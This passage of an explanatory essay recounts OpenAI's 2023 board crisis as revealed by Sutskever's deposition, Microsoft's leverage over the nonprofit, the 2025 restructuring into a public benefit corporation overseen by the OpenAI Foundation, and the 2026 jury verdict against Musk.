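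But wounded pride does not explain Murati's part, because she had no research rivalry with Pachocki. She supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo, and Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The Chinese blog post of 19 November that cast her as one of the plotters was therefore more accurate than it seemed.

The memo's main weakness is that Sutskever did not check what Murati told him. He repeated a story that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati said she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask him. As far as Sutskever knew, nobody on the board spoke to any of the people the memo named as witnesses. He now thinks that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.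 WilmerHale had also found that the directors acted without a full inquiry, although they had cited a "deliberative review" in their announcement.

OpenAI's lawyer drew these admissions from Sutskever, and they suited OpenAI. He still held a stake in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he believed it was probably paying his legal fees. Yet he stood by his basic accusation against Altman, which did not help OpenAI. This makes it more credible that he believed the accusation, but it doesn't prove that each episode happened as he described it.

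Greg Brockman, who is still OpenAI's president, accused no one. In September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he attributed the crisis to "interpersonal tensions" that the leadership had not dealt with in time, and saw no direct causal link with ChatGPT's success. He had good reason to sound conciliatory, because the interview came out the day after OpenAI announced a new model, and he was the subject of Sutskever's second critical memo. "Interpersonal tensions" is also vague enough to cover both lying and jealousy. But Brockman, Scott and Sutskever were on different sides in 2023, and none of them described fear of a dangerous product as the main cause of the quarrel. Sun (2025), a Chinese writer, reached a similar conclusion in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, arguing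 that the crisis was a failure of governance and had nothing to do with ideology.

### What the nonprofit could control

The court documents also show how much power investors had over the nonprofit. Microsoft could not stop the board from dismissing Altman, but since 2019 it had held approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure. Those decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had put in a majority of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted even then that the cap on profits was "terribly constraining", because it was larger than the value of most public companies.

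During the crisis Microsoft's influence went well beyond these rights. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary for Altman, and the company estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion. Microsoft's executives also screened candidates for the board that would supervise the company's largest AI investment. When Altman asked Nadella and Scott about candidates on Tuesday, Nadella answered "No" to one and Scott gave another a "strong strong no".

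The directors seem not to have foreseen any of this. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this was against the mission, Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of the Charter, and a board that can never accept the loss of its company has little power over it. But Sutskever did not agree that things had gone that far, and he testified that he signed the staff letter to save the company. The board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not make the decision last without the support of OpenAI's employees and funders.

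A year later OpenAI's leaders tried to remove the nonprofit's authority as well. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to unwind the capped-profit structure and end the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025 it decided to keep the nonprofit in control, which Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) said left Altman "only partway toward his goal". OpenAI credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, in a statement quoted in Global Relay's *OpenAI keeps non-profit status, with structural change to for-profit unit*. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California.

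On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns, at an implied valuation of $500 billion. Microsoft received 27 per cent. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent, worth roughly $130 billion. The Foundation shares in any success, but it gave up most of the enormous gains from artificial general intelligence that the cap was meant to secure for it.

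People disagree about whether the foundation also gave up control. GeekWire described it as "a minority shareholder in the company it had once controlled". The foundation holds 26 per cent of the shares, but it also has the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, which a shareholder of that size would not normally have. Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. Those who think the attorneys general preserved real control cite these powers, which the original plan would have put at risk.

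Critics doubt that anyone will use the foundation's powers over the company. In the 80,000 Hours podcast *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, discussed how the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. Foundation directors who overruled the company would mostly be overruling themselves. The foundation also lost the old board's power to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. The 2025 agreement gave that decision to an independent panel and gave Microsoft rights to the technology until 2032, whatever the panel decides.

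The critics have the stronger argument about the board. The directors of 2023 had all the legal power they needed, and it did not help them, so preserving that power on paper settles little. But OpenAI's charitable status did restrain the company in 2025, because it gave the attorneys general a say in what happened to the charity's control. Microsoft could put pressure on the board by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, but it had no similar leverage over the state of Delaware. The negotiations also had a deadline, because a large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year.

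Musk tried to undo the result in court, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose by turning into a for-profit business. He sought up to $134 billion in damages. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours to reject his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors found he had sued after the three-year time limit, and that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict therefore does not show which side was right about the history. Musk said he would appeal. According to the Miami Herald, he wrote on X that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact for the jury.

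The verdict removed the main legal threat to the restructuring. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March 2026, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. It was preparing to go public in the last quarter of the year, although some analysts expected a delay into 2027. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2023, but it has far more investors who could lose money if the foundation used its power to dismiss the directors or stop a release.
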